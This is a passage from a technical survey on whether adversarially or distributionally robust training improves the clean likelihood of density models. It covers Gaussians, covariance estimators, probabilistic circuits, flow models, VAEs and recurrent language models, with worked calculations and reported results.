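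$$v_{\mathrm{rob}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|x_i-\mu|+\varepsilon\big)^2=\hat v+2\varepsilon\hat m+\varepsilon^2$$

Here m̂ is the average absolute deviation. Both added terms are positive, so the robust estimate is always larger than the ordinary one. For example, four points with deviations of 0.5, −1, 0.2 and 1.3 give v̂ = 0.745 and m̂ = 0.75. With ε = 0.1, the robust estimate is 0.745 + 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.905, an increase of about a fifth.

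Random noise with standard deviation η widens the fit much less, raising the variance estimate by only η² on average. *Noise Regularization for Conditional Density Estimation* (2019) still recommends it for flexible density models, which overfit severely under plain maximum likelihood. One reason it gives is that the weights of such models often control the density only indirectly, so the effect of weight decay is unclear.

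### When a larger variance helps

When the mean is known, the ordinary estimate v̂ is unbiased, so its average over many samples is σ². Inflating it still helps because underestimating the variance, as happens when a sample is tightly bunched, raises the expected held-out NLL more than overestimating it by the same factor. A model with half the true variance has an expected held-out NLL 0.153 nats above the minimum, compared with 0.097 nats for a model with double the true variance.

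Now multiply v̂ by a constant c. For Gaussian data, nv̂/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, which makes the average of σ²/v̂ equal to n/(n − 2). With 10 observations this is 1.25, and the expected held-out NLL is

$$\tfrac12\left(\log c+\frac{1.25}{c}\right)+\text{constant}$$

The first term is the penalty for spreading probability more thinly, and the second is the penalty for new points landing far out. Their sum is lowest at c = 1.25 and returns to its starting value at about c = 1.59. Any larger factor makes the fit worse than no inflation.

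The same calculation for larger samples gives the following, with the estimation error of the ordinary fit for comparison:

| Observations | Estimation error (nats) | Best c | Gain at best c (nats) | Break-even c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.073 | 1.25 | 0.013 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 0.0052 | 1.020 | 0.0001 | 1.041 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 1.002 | 0.000001 | 1.004 |

The best inflation removes 18% of the estimation error with 10 observations but only 0.2% with 1,000, and larger samples also have less error to begin with.

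Inflating the variance helps more when the mean is also unknown. If the model uses the sample mean of the same 10 points, the best factor rises to 11/7, or about 1.57, and the gain to 0.06 nats. *On Predictive Density Estimation under α-divergence Loss* (2018) reviews similar results for other models. They concern "plug-in" densities, which treat an estimated parameter as if it were the true one. When the score is the expected log-likelihood, expanding the variance by any factor between 1 and some upper limit improves such a density.

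### From an inflation factor to a perturbation radius

For Gaussian data, m̂ is about 0.8σ, so an attack of radius ε inflates the variance by roughly

$$c\approx1+1.6\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}+\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

With 10 observations, the best factor of 1.25 corresponds to a radius of about 0.14σ, and the break-even factor of 1.59 corresponds to a radius of about 0.31σ. With 1,000 observations, the best radius is about 0.0013σ.

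These conversions are only approximate, because a fixed radius inflates a small v̂ proportionally more than a large one. Small estimates do the most harm, so a fixed radius works better than multiplying every estimate by a fixed factor. For 10 observations, a numerical calculation gives a best radius closer to 0.17σ and a break-even radius a little under 0.4σ. At the best radius, adversarial training removes more than a third of the estimation error, about twice as much as the best fixed factor does.

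The benefit disappears quickly if the radius stays fixed while the sample grows. With 1,000 observations, a radius of 0.17σ adds about 0.016 nats of bias to the held-out NLL. This is about thirty times the ordinary fit's entire estimation error, so robust training can't improve the held-out NLL on average.

*Robust Maximum Likelihood Estimation* likewise reports that robust estimators beat classical ones for a range of uncertainty sizes in simulations with normally distributed data. But the simulated data contained errors, so the gains partly reflect protection against bad data and don't show an improvement on clean data.

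### When the model already knows the true distribution

Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, reached a less favourable conclusion from almost the same model. A flow model turns random noise into data through an invertible function, so its likelihoods can be computed exactly. If the function is linear and the noise is Gaussian, the model is itself a Gaussian. Pope and colleagues assumed that the data have variance σ² in each of d directions and that the model is trained on the whole distribution rather than a finite sample. Ordinary training then recovers the true density with no estimation error, so any change to the variance lowers the clean likelihood.

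The attacker may move each point by a Euclidean distance of up to ε, and again does best by pushing it straight outward. One round of retraining on the attacked points leaves the mean alone and multiplies the variance by 1 + α, where

$$\alpha=\frac{2\sqrt2\,\varepsilon}{d}\,\frac{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{d+1}{2}\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac d2\right)}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{d}$$

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In this formula, ε is measured in units of the standard deviation σ. For d = 1, α is 1.6ε + ε², which matches the inflation factor above.

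After m rounds the variance is σ²(1 + α)^m. The loss of clean log-likelihood and the sensitivity to attack, meaning the further drop that an attack of radius ε causes, are then

$$\text{clean loss}=\frac d2\left[m\log(1+\alpha)+\frac{1}{(1+\alpha)^m}-1\right]$$

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{d\,\alpha}{2(1+\alpha)^m}$$

The clean loss is zero only at m = 0 and grows with every round, while the sensitivity shrinks. With 10 dimensions and ε = 0.5, α is almost exactly one third, and the formulas give:

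| Rounds | Clean loss (nats) | Sensitivity (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.43 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 9.67 | 0.09 |

The first round raises the clean loss only slightly, because that loss is flat near the true variance, but later rounds raise it much more. Pope and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, enough rounds will reduce the damage from an attack below any chosen level. This happens because the density becomes so wide that it has nearly the same value at the original point and the attacked one, and by then it carries little information about the data.

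The first round of retraining already solves the min-max problem, because the best attack on this model is always a push outward by ε, whatever the variance. Attacking the original data again and refitting would return the same variance. To reach (1 + α)^m, each round has to treat the previous round's fitted model as the new data distribution and enlarge the radius in proportion to that model's standard deviation. A point can then end up much further than ε from where it started, so the later rounds no longer solve the original problem. Only the row for one round applies to a defender with one fixed radius.

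Whether robust training helps also depends on the type of attack. Pope and colleagues consider an attacker who must add the same change to every point. The most harmful change lies along the direction in which the data vary least. Retraining on the shifted data moves the model's mean without widening its covariance or otherwise changing it, so the same attack works again. The misplaced mean also makes the model fit clean data worse.

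This is consistent with the gain with 10 observations, because a model fitted to the whole population corresponds to an infinite sample. The deep image models in the same paper also had a worse clean NLL after adversarial training, but they were trained on finite data, and the analysis doesn't establish the cause.

### Many variables and few samples

A Gaussian over many variables has a covariance matrix instead of a single variance. The matrix's eigenvectors are the independent directions of variation, and its eigenvalues are the variances along them. The sample covariance Σ̂ exaggerates the differences between these variances, so on average its largest eigenvalue is too large and its smallest is too small. The NLL divides squared deviations by the variances, so underestimated variances increase the NLL on new data the most.

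If there are fewer samples than variables, Σ̂ has at least one eigenvalue of zero, so it has no inverse. The training points then have no spread in some direction, and a model can raise their likelihood without limit by shrinking its variance in that direction. Maximum likelihood therefore has no solution.

Nguyen, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Inverse Covariance Estimation*, solved this problem with a worst-case criterion. They measured the quality of an estimate X of the inverse covariance by Stein's loss:

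$$L(X)=-\log\det(X\Sigma_0)+\mathrm{tr}(X\Sigma_0)-d$$

Σ₀ is the true covariance and d the number of variables. When the mean is known, Stein's loss is exactly twice the expected held-out NLL in excess of the minimum, so a lower Stein's loss means a higher clean likelihood. Σ₀ is unknown in practice, so they let an attacker choose any Gaussian within a Wasserstein distance ρ (of order 2) of the one fitted to the sample, and minimised the loss under the worst choice:

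$$\min_{X\succ0}\;\Big\{-\log\det X+\max_{W_2(S,\hat\Sigma)\le\rho}\mathrm{tr}(SX)\Big\}$$

Unlike the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the Wasserstein distance stays finite even when Σ̂ has zero eigenvalues. *Distributionally Robust Parametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence for a broader family of distributions. Its motivation is also that maximum likelihood tends to overfit small samples.

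The solution, called the Wasserstein shrinkage estimator, keeps the eigenvectors of Σ̂ and changes only the spread along each one. If sᵢ is the sample standard deviation in direction i, the new standard deviation tᵢ satisfies

$$t_i=s_i+\frac{\kappa}{t_i},\qquad\sum_{i=1}^d(t_i-s_i)^2=\rho^2$$

The second equation sets the constant κ so that the attacker uses the whole budget. Because κ is divided by tᵢ, the density widens more in narrow directions than in broad ones. An attacker gains most in the narrow directions, since a small displacement there causes a large drop in density.

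If three directions have sample standard deviations of 2, 0.2 and 0, setting ρ = 0.5 changes them to 2.07, 0.50 and 0.39. The largest hardly changes, while the zero becomes positive, which makes the covariance matrix invertible. As ρ grows, all the variances increase and their ratios approach 1, but their order stays the same. "Shrinkage" refers to the inverse covariance, whose eigenvalues fall towards zero as the variances rise.

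With a different loss, robust estimation can narrow the density instead of widening it. In *A Geometric Unification of Distributionally Robust Covariance Estimators*, Yue, Rychener and colleagues (2024) minimise the worst case of a criterion based on the squared error in the covariance matrix itself. The attacker increases this error most by making the true variances smaller, so the robust estimator shrinks the covariance eigenvalues towards zero. When the attacker targets the likelihood, robust estimation widens the density because an attack lowers the likelihood most when the fitted variances are too small.

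### Experiments with the Wasserstein shrinkage estimator

Nguyen and colleagues compared their estimator with two established ones. Linear shrinkage averages Σ̂ with a matrix that has the same variances but no correlations. The other adds an ℓ1 penalty on the entries of the inverse covariance to the likelihood, much as lasso does in regression. On simulated data with 20 variables and 10 to 60 samples, the Wasserstein estimator had the lowest Stein's loss in every setting. Its advantage was smaller over the ℓ1 method than over linear shrinkage, and in both cases was largest for small samples. However, the researchers used the true covariance to choose each method's tuning parameter, so these results show what each method could achieve with ideal tuning.

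The test closest to held-out likelihood on real data used satellite measurements of sunlight over a Swiss mountain region. Each estimate used one year of daily measurements at 400 pixels, so there were fewer days than pixels. The Wasserstein estimator's Stein loss against the covariance of the other 12 years was 13.5% lower than the ℓ1 method's, with both at their best settings. This version of the estimator also assumed that distant pixels were independent given all the others, so robustness may explain only part of the improvement.

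Results were mixed on other tasks, which measure likelihood less directly. In classifying leukaemia samples from 100 gene measurements, the estimator got 31 of 34 test cases right, compared with 28 for each rival. In a second task, the aim was to choose share portfolios with minimum variance, and the ℓ1 method did this best on both datasets. The Wasserstein portfolios had higher average returns, although neither method optimised for returns.

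### How fast the radius should shrink

Blanchet and Si (2019), in *Optimal Uncertainty Size in Distributionally Robust Inverse Covariance Estimation*, proved that the radius ρ with the best expected Stein's loss is always positive when there are more samples than variables, and that it shrinks as 1/n for large samples. A radius chosen so that the attacker's set probably contains the true distribution is therefore too large. It shrinks only as 1/√n, the rate at which the fitted Gaussian approaches the true one.

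In one dimension, the estimator adds the radius ρ to the sample standard deviation, and the best ρ approaches 1.5σ/n. With 1,000 observations this is 0.0015σ, while the sample standard deviation is typically off by about 0.022σ. Blanchet and Si checked the formula by simulating samples of 10 to 1,000 observations, and the best radius fell almost exactly in proportion to 1/n. The formula also fit well with three and five variables. In the 20-variable simulations of Nguyen and colleagues, the best radius fell more slowly, roughly as n^−0.61 to n^−0.68. Those samples were probably too small relative to the number of variables for the 1/n rate to appear.

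Xie (2026), in *Adversarially Perturbed Precision Matrix Estimation*, instead caps the change to each point at δ, as adversarial training usually does. Xie states that, for Euclidean changes, the result is equivalent to the Wasserstein shrinkage estimator. However, the two match exactly only if the attacker can pool the budget across points. With the four deviations from earlier and a radius of 0.1, the cap per point gives a variance of 0.905, while the pooled budget gives (0.863 + 0.1)² = 0.928. Pooling lets the attacker move distant points further, and each extra unit of movement raises the model's loss more at those points.

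Xie also considers an attacker who can change every variable by up to δ. Finding the exact worst case is computationally intractable in general, so Xie minimises an upper bound on it. The bound adds a penalty on the absolute values of the inverse covariance's entries, with heavier weights for variables of larger average size. The penalty can set entries to exactly zero, as maximum-norm training does with regression weights.

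For both kinds of attacker, Xie shows that if δ shrinks faster than 1/√n, the bias becomes negligible beside the sampling error as n grows. If δ shrinks at 1/√n or more slowly, the bias remains in the limit.

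## Do robustly trained density models fit clean data better or worse?

Robustly trained density models usually fit clean data worse than ordinary ones, though one group of researchers found that they sometimes fit it better. The Gaussian calculations predict both results, because widening a density helps only when the sample is small and the perturbation radius is smaller still. Models fitted to real data are much more flexible than a Gaussian, so a defence has more estimation error to remove but also more fine detail to blur.

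### Probabilistic circuits

A probabilistic circuit is a density model that builds a complicated distribution out of simple ones by adding and multiplying. Circuits suit this question because their likelihoods are exact and cheap to compute. They have three kinds of node:

- An input node holds a distribution over one variable, such as the probability that a bit is 1.
- A product node multiplies the probabilities from its children, which treats them as independent.
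- A sum node takes a weighted average of its children, which makes it a mixture.

A circuit for two bits could have a top node that mixes two products, with weights 0.6 and 0.4. Each bit has a 0.9 chance of being 1 in the first product and a 0.2 chance in the second. The bits are independent within each product, so the probability that both are 1 is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.502. Mixing the products makes the bits correlated.

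The children of a product node must cover different variables, and the children of a sum node must cover the same ones. These rules make it easy to ignore a variable. To find the probability that the first bit is 1, we replace the second bit's input nodes with the number 1 and get 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. However, *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2025) proves that approximating an arbitrary distribution is NP-hard for any model that can do such calculations efficiently. A circuit of practical size may therefore fit poorly even with unlimited data.

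Large circuits also overfit. *Tractable Regularization of Probabilistic Circuits* (Liu and Van den Broeck, 2021) uses entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability, as a warning sign of overfitting. On a set of protein sequences, a severely overfitted model had an entropy of 92, while a model that generalised well had an entropy of 177. So circuits can be too narrow, much like a Gaussian fitted to ten points.

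### Robust maximum likelihood on a circuit

Robust maximum likelihood is distributionally robust optimisation with the negative log-likelihood as the loss. The methods for circuits differ mainly in which corrupted versions of the data the adversary may choose.

Peddi, Rahman and Gogate (2022), in *Robust learning of tractable probabilistic models*, take the circuit's structure as given and adjust its parameters by gradient-based local search. Their adversary works on binary data and may flip up to h bits of each example, a limit on the Hamming distance. Checking every combination becomes impossible as h grows, because there are more than 8 trillion ways to flip five bits out of 1,000. A greedy attack instead flips the most damaging bit and repeats, which takes about 5,000 likelihood evaluations for five flips.

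For continuous data, *Learning Distributionally Robust Tractable Probabilistic Models in Continuous Domains* (Dong, Amato and colleagues, 2024) shows that the robust problem is efficient to solve if the model has exact log-likelihoods and learns efficiently from weighted data. Both properties suit an adversary that reweights the training examples. *Distributionally Robust Parametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation* notes that this reweighting arises when the Kullback-Leibler divergence limits the adversary's choice. The worst-case weights are then proportional to exp(NLL/τ), where NLL is an example's negative log-likelihood and a smaller τ means a stronger adversary. With τ = 2, three examples with NLLs of 1, 2 and 5 nats get 10%, 16% and 74% of the weight. Training alternates between computing these weights and refitting the model to the weighted data.

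Reweighting is limited as a regulariser because it can't create new data points. If a model has memorised its training set so thoroughly that every example has the same likelihood, reweighting the examples doesn't change the loss.

Ciotinga, Dai and Choi (2026), in *PETER*, start from a trained circuit and make it robust without any data. Their adversary is a second circuit with the same structure, which must stay within a distance ε of the original. They measure this by the Circuit-Wasserstein distance, an upper bound on the ordinary Wasserstein distance that a computer can calculate node by node. Training alternates between two steps:

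1. Draw samples from the adversary's circuit and update the robust circuit to make them more likely.
2. Update the adversary's circuit several times to make its samples less likely under the robust circuit, with a penalty that grows whenever the distance exceeds ε.

PETER widens a fitted model without using the data again, so it can't distinguish the details of that model that came from chance patterns in the sample.

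### A gain with continuous data, losses with binary data

Dong and colleagues provide the direct evidence for a gain. On several real-world datasets, their method achieved significantly higher log-likelihoods on adversarial test data. It also "at times" achieved a higher average log-likelihood on the uncorrupted test set, which they call remarkable. Occasional small gains can occur by chance when models are compared on several datasets, so this is better evidence that robust training can improve clean fit than that it tends to improve it.

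Ciotinga and colleagues compared ordinary maximum likelihood with PETER and with Peddi and colleagues' method on seven binary datasets, using budgets of 1, 3 and 5 flipped bits. The circuit trained with maximum likelihood had the best clean likelihood in all 21 comparisons. On NLTCS, a survey of disability among older people, training with a budget of 1 lowered the clean log-likelihood from −6.09 to −6.79 with PETER and to −9.36 with Peddi's method. On BBC, which records the words in news articles, the same budget lowered it only from −250.20 to −250.30 with PETER and to −250.72 with Peddi's method.

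The table gives the loss of clean log-likelihood in nats per example, next to the size of the standard version of each dataset:

| Dataset | Variables | Training examples | PETER, budget 1 | Peddi, budget 1 | PETER, budget 5 | Peddi, budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLTCS | 16 | 16,181 | 0.70 | 3.27 | 3.81 | 4.77 |
| MSNBC | 17 | 291,326 | 0.62 | 2.71 | 4.33 | 3.49 |
| Plants | 69 | 17,412 | 0.52 | 6.55 | 2.77 | 9.18 |
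| Netflix | 100 | 15,000 | 0.07 | 1.23 | 1.62 | 2.51 |
| DNA | 180 | 1,600 | 1.08 | 2.72 | 4.26 | 5.88 |
| Movie | 500 | 4,524 | 1.26 | 2.21 | 3.28 | 6.53 |
| BBC | 1,058 | 1,670 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 2.32 |

Some of these losses are severe. A model that treats each of NLTCS's 16 bits as a fair coin scores −11.09, and Peddi's method with a budget of 5 scores −10.86, so it has learned almost nothing about the data. PETER did better than Peddi's method on clean data in 19 of the 21 comparisons, all except MSNBC with budgets of 3 and 5. This may be partly because PETER's adversary is weaker. The Circuit-Wasserstein distance overstates how far the adversary has moved, so a nominal budget of 5 allows less corruption than a true budget of 5 would. Ciotinga and colleagues give this as the likely reason PETER sometimes protects less well at high budgets.

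The smallest differences deserve some caution because the clean scores have no error bars. PETER's clean score on Movie dropped by 1.26 nats with a budget of 1 but only 0.57 with a budget of 3. A larger budget should generally cause a larger drop, so the scores probably vary by half a nat or more from training alone.

One possible reason robust training works better on continuous data is that overfitting can do more damage there, because a continuous density has no upper limit, while the probability of a binary example cannot exceed 1.

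### Budget, dimension and sample size

One flipped bit is 6% of an NLTCS example but only 0.1% of a BBC example. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that d independent bits are each 1 with probability p, where p is below one half. The most damaging flip turns a common 0 into a rare 1, so an adversary with budget h adds h ones to each example. The robust estimate of p rises to p + h/d, which costs roughly

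$$\frac{h^2}{2d\,p(1-p)}$$

nats on clean data. With p = 0.1 and h = 1, the exact cost is 0.26 nats for 16 bits and 0.006 nats for 1,000 bits. The same budget does less harm in a larger example because each bit's probability has to change less.

Robust training could improve the fit by reducing estimation error. In large samples, a model with k free parameters has an estimation error of about k/(2n) nats. With the 16,181 examples in NLTCS, a model would need over 8,000 parameters for this error to reach 0.26 nats, and robust training would have to remove all of it just to break even. With the 1,670 examples in BBC, even a model of 1,000 independent bits has an estimation error of about 0.3 nats, far more than 0.006. We would therefore most expect a gain on BBC, and its loss is one of the smallest.

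The real circuits lost more log-likelihood than this calculation suggests, probably because their bits are not independent. In the simple model, flipping a 0 lowers the log-likelihood by 2.2 nats. A greedy flip lowered the ordinary circuit's log-likelihood by 5.2 nats on NLTCS and 8.5 on BBC, since a wrong bit can create a combination that rarely occurs. To limit these drops, a model has to give such combinations much more probability.

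Dimension and sample size can't be the whole explanation either. DNA has more variables and far fewer examples than Netflix, yet PETER lost 1.08 nats on DNA and 0.07 on Netflix. Nobody varied the sample size within a single dataset, and Ciotinga and colleagues don't report training scores that would show how much each circuit overfitted.

### How much clean fit must a robust model give up?

Some of the loss in clean log-likelihood is avoidable. If one randomly chosen bit is flipped in half of the ordinary NLTCS circuit's samples, chosen at random, the resulting distribution gives every example at least half of its old probability. Clean log-likelihood therefore falls by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, to no lower than −6.78.

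If an attacker flips any one bit of a clean example, the new distribution gives the altered example at least 1/32 of the probability that the ordinary circuit gave the clean one, because half of the samples have a flipped bit and one in 16 of those has this particular bit flipped. The average log-likelihood is therefore at least −6.09 − log 32 = −9.56, whichever bits the attacker chooses.

Peddi's method scored −9.36 on clean NLTCS data and −10.91 on attacked data with a budget of 1, worse than the simple mixture on both. The comparison favours Peddi's method, because Ciotinga and colleagues designed their attack against the ordinary circuit. Most of the fit it loses on clean data in this dataset therefore can't be necessary for robustness. Either the fixed structure of the circuit can't represent a better compromise or the local search didn't find one. PETER scored −6.79 and −9.31, about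 the same as the simple mixture.

The mixture shows that a model can become robust to one flip without losing much clean likelihood, but it doesn't improve clean likelihood. Clean likelihood improves only if the extra probability goes to combinations whose probability the ordinary circuit underestimates.

### Data softening

Liu and Van den Broeck spread probability around the training examples without an adversary. Their method, data softening, replaces each binary example with a distribution over all possible examples. Each bit independently keeps its value with probability β and flips otherwise. With β = 0.9, the example (1, 0) becomes a mixture of 81% (1, 0), 9% (0, 0), 9% (1, 1) and 1% (0, 1).

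A softened dataset contains every possible combination of bits, so it is too large to write out when there are many variables. A circuit can still learn from it in time proportional to the circuit's size times the number of original examples, because the noise is independent across variables and product nodes split the variables into separate groups. The same task is intractable in general for a single logistic neuron.

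Softening consistently improved test likelihood for many kinds of circuits. Together with a reward for high entropy, it gave the best results then known on 10 of 20 standard benchmarks for discrete data. The PETER experiments drew on the same family of benchmarks, so a lack of overfitting in circuits probably doesn't explain why the robust methods failed there. More plausibly, those methods widened the distribution too much or in the wrong places.

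One random flip lowered the ordinary circuit's score by only 2.3 nats on NLTCS, compared with 5.2 for a greedy flip. The strength of softening is also easier to adjust than a Hamming budget, because researchers can set β as close to 1 as they need to fit the clean data, while even the smallest Hamming budget allows one whole flip in every example.

Where the extra probability goes also matters. Laplace smoothing, a common regulariser for simpler probabilistic models, adds the same amount to every child of a sum node, even though one child may cover a handful of combinations and another millions. When coverage is this uneven, equal smoothing biases the node toward the children that cover very little. In circuits for the 20 benchmarks, Liu and Van den Broeck found that more than a fifth of the larger sum nodes had children whose coverage differed by a factor of at least 100.

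### Flow models of images

Pope and colleagues tested their ideas on GLOW, a deep flow model, as well as on Gaussians. They trained one version on clean images, one on adversarial images only and one on equal numbers of both. The attacks during training took ten steps and could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255. The table gives the average NLL on test images in bits per dimension, where lower is better, for CIFAR-10 and for LSUN, a collection of bedroom photographs:

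| Attack radius | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, adversarial | CIFAR-10, mixed | LSUN, standard | LSUN, adversarial | LSUN, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 2,000,000 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 27.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

Neither defence improved clean likelihood. On CIFAR-10, purely adversarial training worsened it by 1.3 bits per dimension, or about 4,000 bits per image, and mixed training worsened it by 0.2, or about 600 bits per image. But both defences helped greatly under attack. At an attack radius of 8, the standard model did far worse than uniform guessing, which gives all 256 pixel values equal probability and scores 8 bits per dimension, while both defended models still did better than uniform guessing.

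At this radius, a model can't be both insensitive to attack and as good as standard GLOW on clean data. The attacker can move each pixel value within a range 16 levels wide. Total probability can't exceed 1, so somewhere in that range the density must be at most 1/16 per dimension, which is an NLL of 4 bits. This bound is somewhat lower for pixels that are nearly black or white. Standard GLOW has an NLL of 3.4 on clean CIFAR-10 images, so any model that matches it must do worse on some attacked images.

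Mixed training seems to avoid this by treating clean and attacked images differently. The mixed model's score on CIFAR-10 jumps from 3.6 to 4.7 when the attacker may change each pixel by one level, then stays close to that of the purely adversarial model, which starts at 4.7 and rises only to 4.9. The mixed model has probably learned something like a mixture of two densities, a narrow one for clean images and a wide one for attacked images.

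An actual mixture, which averages the densities of the standard and adversarially trained models, would do slightly better. On any image, it is at most 1 bit, or 0.0003 bits per dimension, worse than the better of the two models. It would therefore score about 3.4 bits per dimension on clean CIFAR-10 images and 5.8 at a radius of 8. Theis and colleagues relied on the same property when they mixed a density model with noise. Robustness at this level therefore doesn't require the remaining loss from mixed training, which comes from the limits of a single network or of its training.

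We can't tell from these results how much GLOW had overfitted, because Pope and colleagues report no training likelihoods. They also trained every defended model at a radius of 8, so their results don't show what a smaller radius would do.

The paper also reports attacks on a second flow model, RealNVP, but no defended version of it. On photographs of faces, a ten-step attack at a radius of 8 raised the NLL from 2.9 to 14.3 bits per dimension, and a fifty-step attack raised it to 24.9. Uniform random noise raised it only to 5.8. If GLOW behaves similarly, a ten-step attack falls well short of the worst case, and GLOW's adversarial training solved the min-max problem only roughly.

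### Certified training of variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder models an image through a small set of hidden variables. An encoder network maps the image to a distribution over the hidden variables, and a decoder network turns hidden variables back into an image. The exact likelihood requires averaging over every possible value of the hidden variables, so training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood instead:

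$$\log p(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the image x from the hidden variables z. The second penalises the encoder's distribution q for differing from a fixed prior.

An attack algorithm can miss the worst change to an image. Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, avoid the problem by computing a score that no attack within the radius can push the model below:

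1. Replace each pixel x with the interval from x − ε to x + ε.
2. Pass the intervals through each layer. For a unit with weights 2 and −1 and two inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, the output lies between 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8.
3. From the final intervals, calculate the largest possible reconstruction error and the largest possible penalty.
4. Update both networks to improve the resulting worst-case score.

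They trained models at five radii, with ε as a fraction of the pixel range. Clean test scores, where higher is better, fell at every step:

| Training radius | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −28.36 | −76.13 |
| 0.01 | −32.35 | −92.74 |
| 0.02 | −33.97 | −97.39 |
| 0.05 | −36.78 | −105.17 |
| 0.1 | −43.41 | −138.55 |

Adversarial training made the model more robust to attack. On a sample of ten digits, an attack with radius 0.1 lowered the ordinary model's score from −28.28 to −113.97, but lowered the score of the model adversarially trained at that radius only from −41.31 to −50.06.

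Two features of the method may exaggerate the drop in clean performance. The intervals assume that every unit can reach its worst value at the same time, so training guards against a stronger attacker than any real one. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.1, the guaranteed score was −296.52, compared with a clean score of −138.55. The scores are also lower bounds on the likelihood, so a fall may partly reflect a looser bound rather than a lower likelihood.

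The ordinary models barely overfit, so a defence had almost no overfitting to remove. On MNIST, the test score was slightly better than the training score of −28.54, and on CIFAR-10 it was only 0.05 worse than the training score. The smallest radius lowered the CIFAR-10 test score by 16.6, more than 300 times the gap between the ordinary model's training and test scores.

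## Can adversarial training improve a language model's predictions of clean text?

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so it is a density model for text. In small language models that overfit, adversarial training has lowered the perplexity of clean held-out text, which means it raised the text's likelihood. Researchers now mostly use adversarial training to stop large models from answering harmful requests, and they check for damage with benchmarks and refusal rates instead of perplexity.

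### The adversarial softmax

The clearest gains come from Wang, Gong and Liu (2019), in *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training*. They used recurrent neural networks, which read a text one word at a time and summarise it so far in a vector h. Each word i in the vocabulary also has a vector wᵢ, its output embedding. The word's score is the inner product wᵢᵀh, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

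$$p(i\mid h)=\frac{\exp(w_i^\top h)}{\sum_j\exp(w_j^\top h)}$$

The adversary may move every output embedding by a Euclidean distance of up to ε/2, and may choose new movements at each position in the training text. It does most damage by lowering the score of the word that really came next and raising all the others. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so moving the correct word's embedding alone by ε has the same effect. The score falls fastest when the embedding moves directly against h. The worst perturbation is therefore −εh/‖h‖, which lowers the correct word's score by ε‖h‖:

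$$p_{\mathrm{adv}}(i\mid h)=\frac{\exp(w_i^\top h-\varepsilon\|h\|)}{\exp(w_i^\top h-\varepsilon\|h\|)+\sum_{j\ne i}\exp(w_j^\top h)}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the first is correct. Its probability is 0.67. If ε‖h‖ = 0.5, the adversary lowers the correct word's score to 1.5 and its probability to 0.55, which raises the NLL from 0.41 to 0.60. This is the same margin shift as in logistic regression, with h in place of the weights, so words that the model already predicts confidently add little to the loss.

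With the exact formula, the attack takes almost no extra computation, whereas PGD needs several passes through the network. Wang and colleagues set ε to 0.005 times the length of the correct word's embedding. The penalty is then 0.5% of the highest score that the word could get from any context vector of the same length as h. They left the penalty's gradient out of the updates because including it made the training error diverge within a few epochs. The algorithm therefore solves the min-max problem only approximately.

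### Why the embeddings move apart

If word i still beats word j after the attack in some context h, then

$$(w_i-w_j)^\top h>\varepsilon\|h\|$$

An inner product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the distance between wᵢ and wⱼ is greater than ε. If a word scores highest under attack in at least one context, its vector is therefore more than ε away from every other word's vector. This guarantee doesn't cover words that never score highest under attack.

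Earlier work had linked well-separated embeddings to better generalisation, and some researchers had added a penalty on the similarity of every pair of words. That takes a lot of computation for a large vocabulary, which the adversarial softmax avoids. But its guarantee is weak at the strength Wang and colleagues used, because ε is 0.5% of the length of the word's embedding. Their measurements are more persuasive than the theorem. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, adversarial training moved words farther from their nearest neighbours and spread the embeddings more evenly over the available dimensions. This doesn't establish that the spacing caused the better predictions.

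### Lower perplexity on three datasets

For the two smaller datasets, the baseline was AWD-LSTM, a recurrent network that already used dropout and several other regularisers. For WikiText-103, it was a faster kind of recurrent network. The table gives test perplexities without dynamic evaluation, which keeps adjusting the model as it processes the test text. The gain in nats per word is the logarithm of the ratio of the two perplexities.

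| Dataset | Training words | Ordinary perplexity | Adversarial perplexity | Gain (nats per word) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.9 million | 57.30 | 55.01 | 0.041 |
| WikiText-2 | 2 million | 65.80 | 61.56 | 0.067 |
| WikiText-103 | 103 million | 33.0 | 31.6 | 0.043 |

These are real gains in the likelihood of clean text. A gain of 0.041 nats per word adds up to more than 3,300 nats over the 82,000 words of the Penn Treebank test set.

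The training curves suggest that adversarial training acts as a regulariser. On WikiText-2, the adversarially trained model had a higher training error than the baseline at the same stage, but a clearly lower validation error. Attack strength also had the effect expected of a regulariser on Penn Treebank. The model overfitted with no perturbation and underfitted at a relative perturbation of 0.05, while values between 0.001 and 0.01 worked about equally well.

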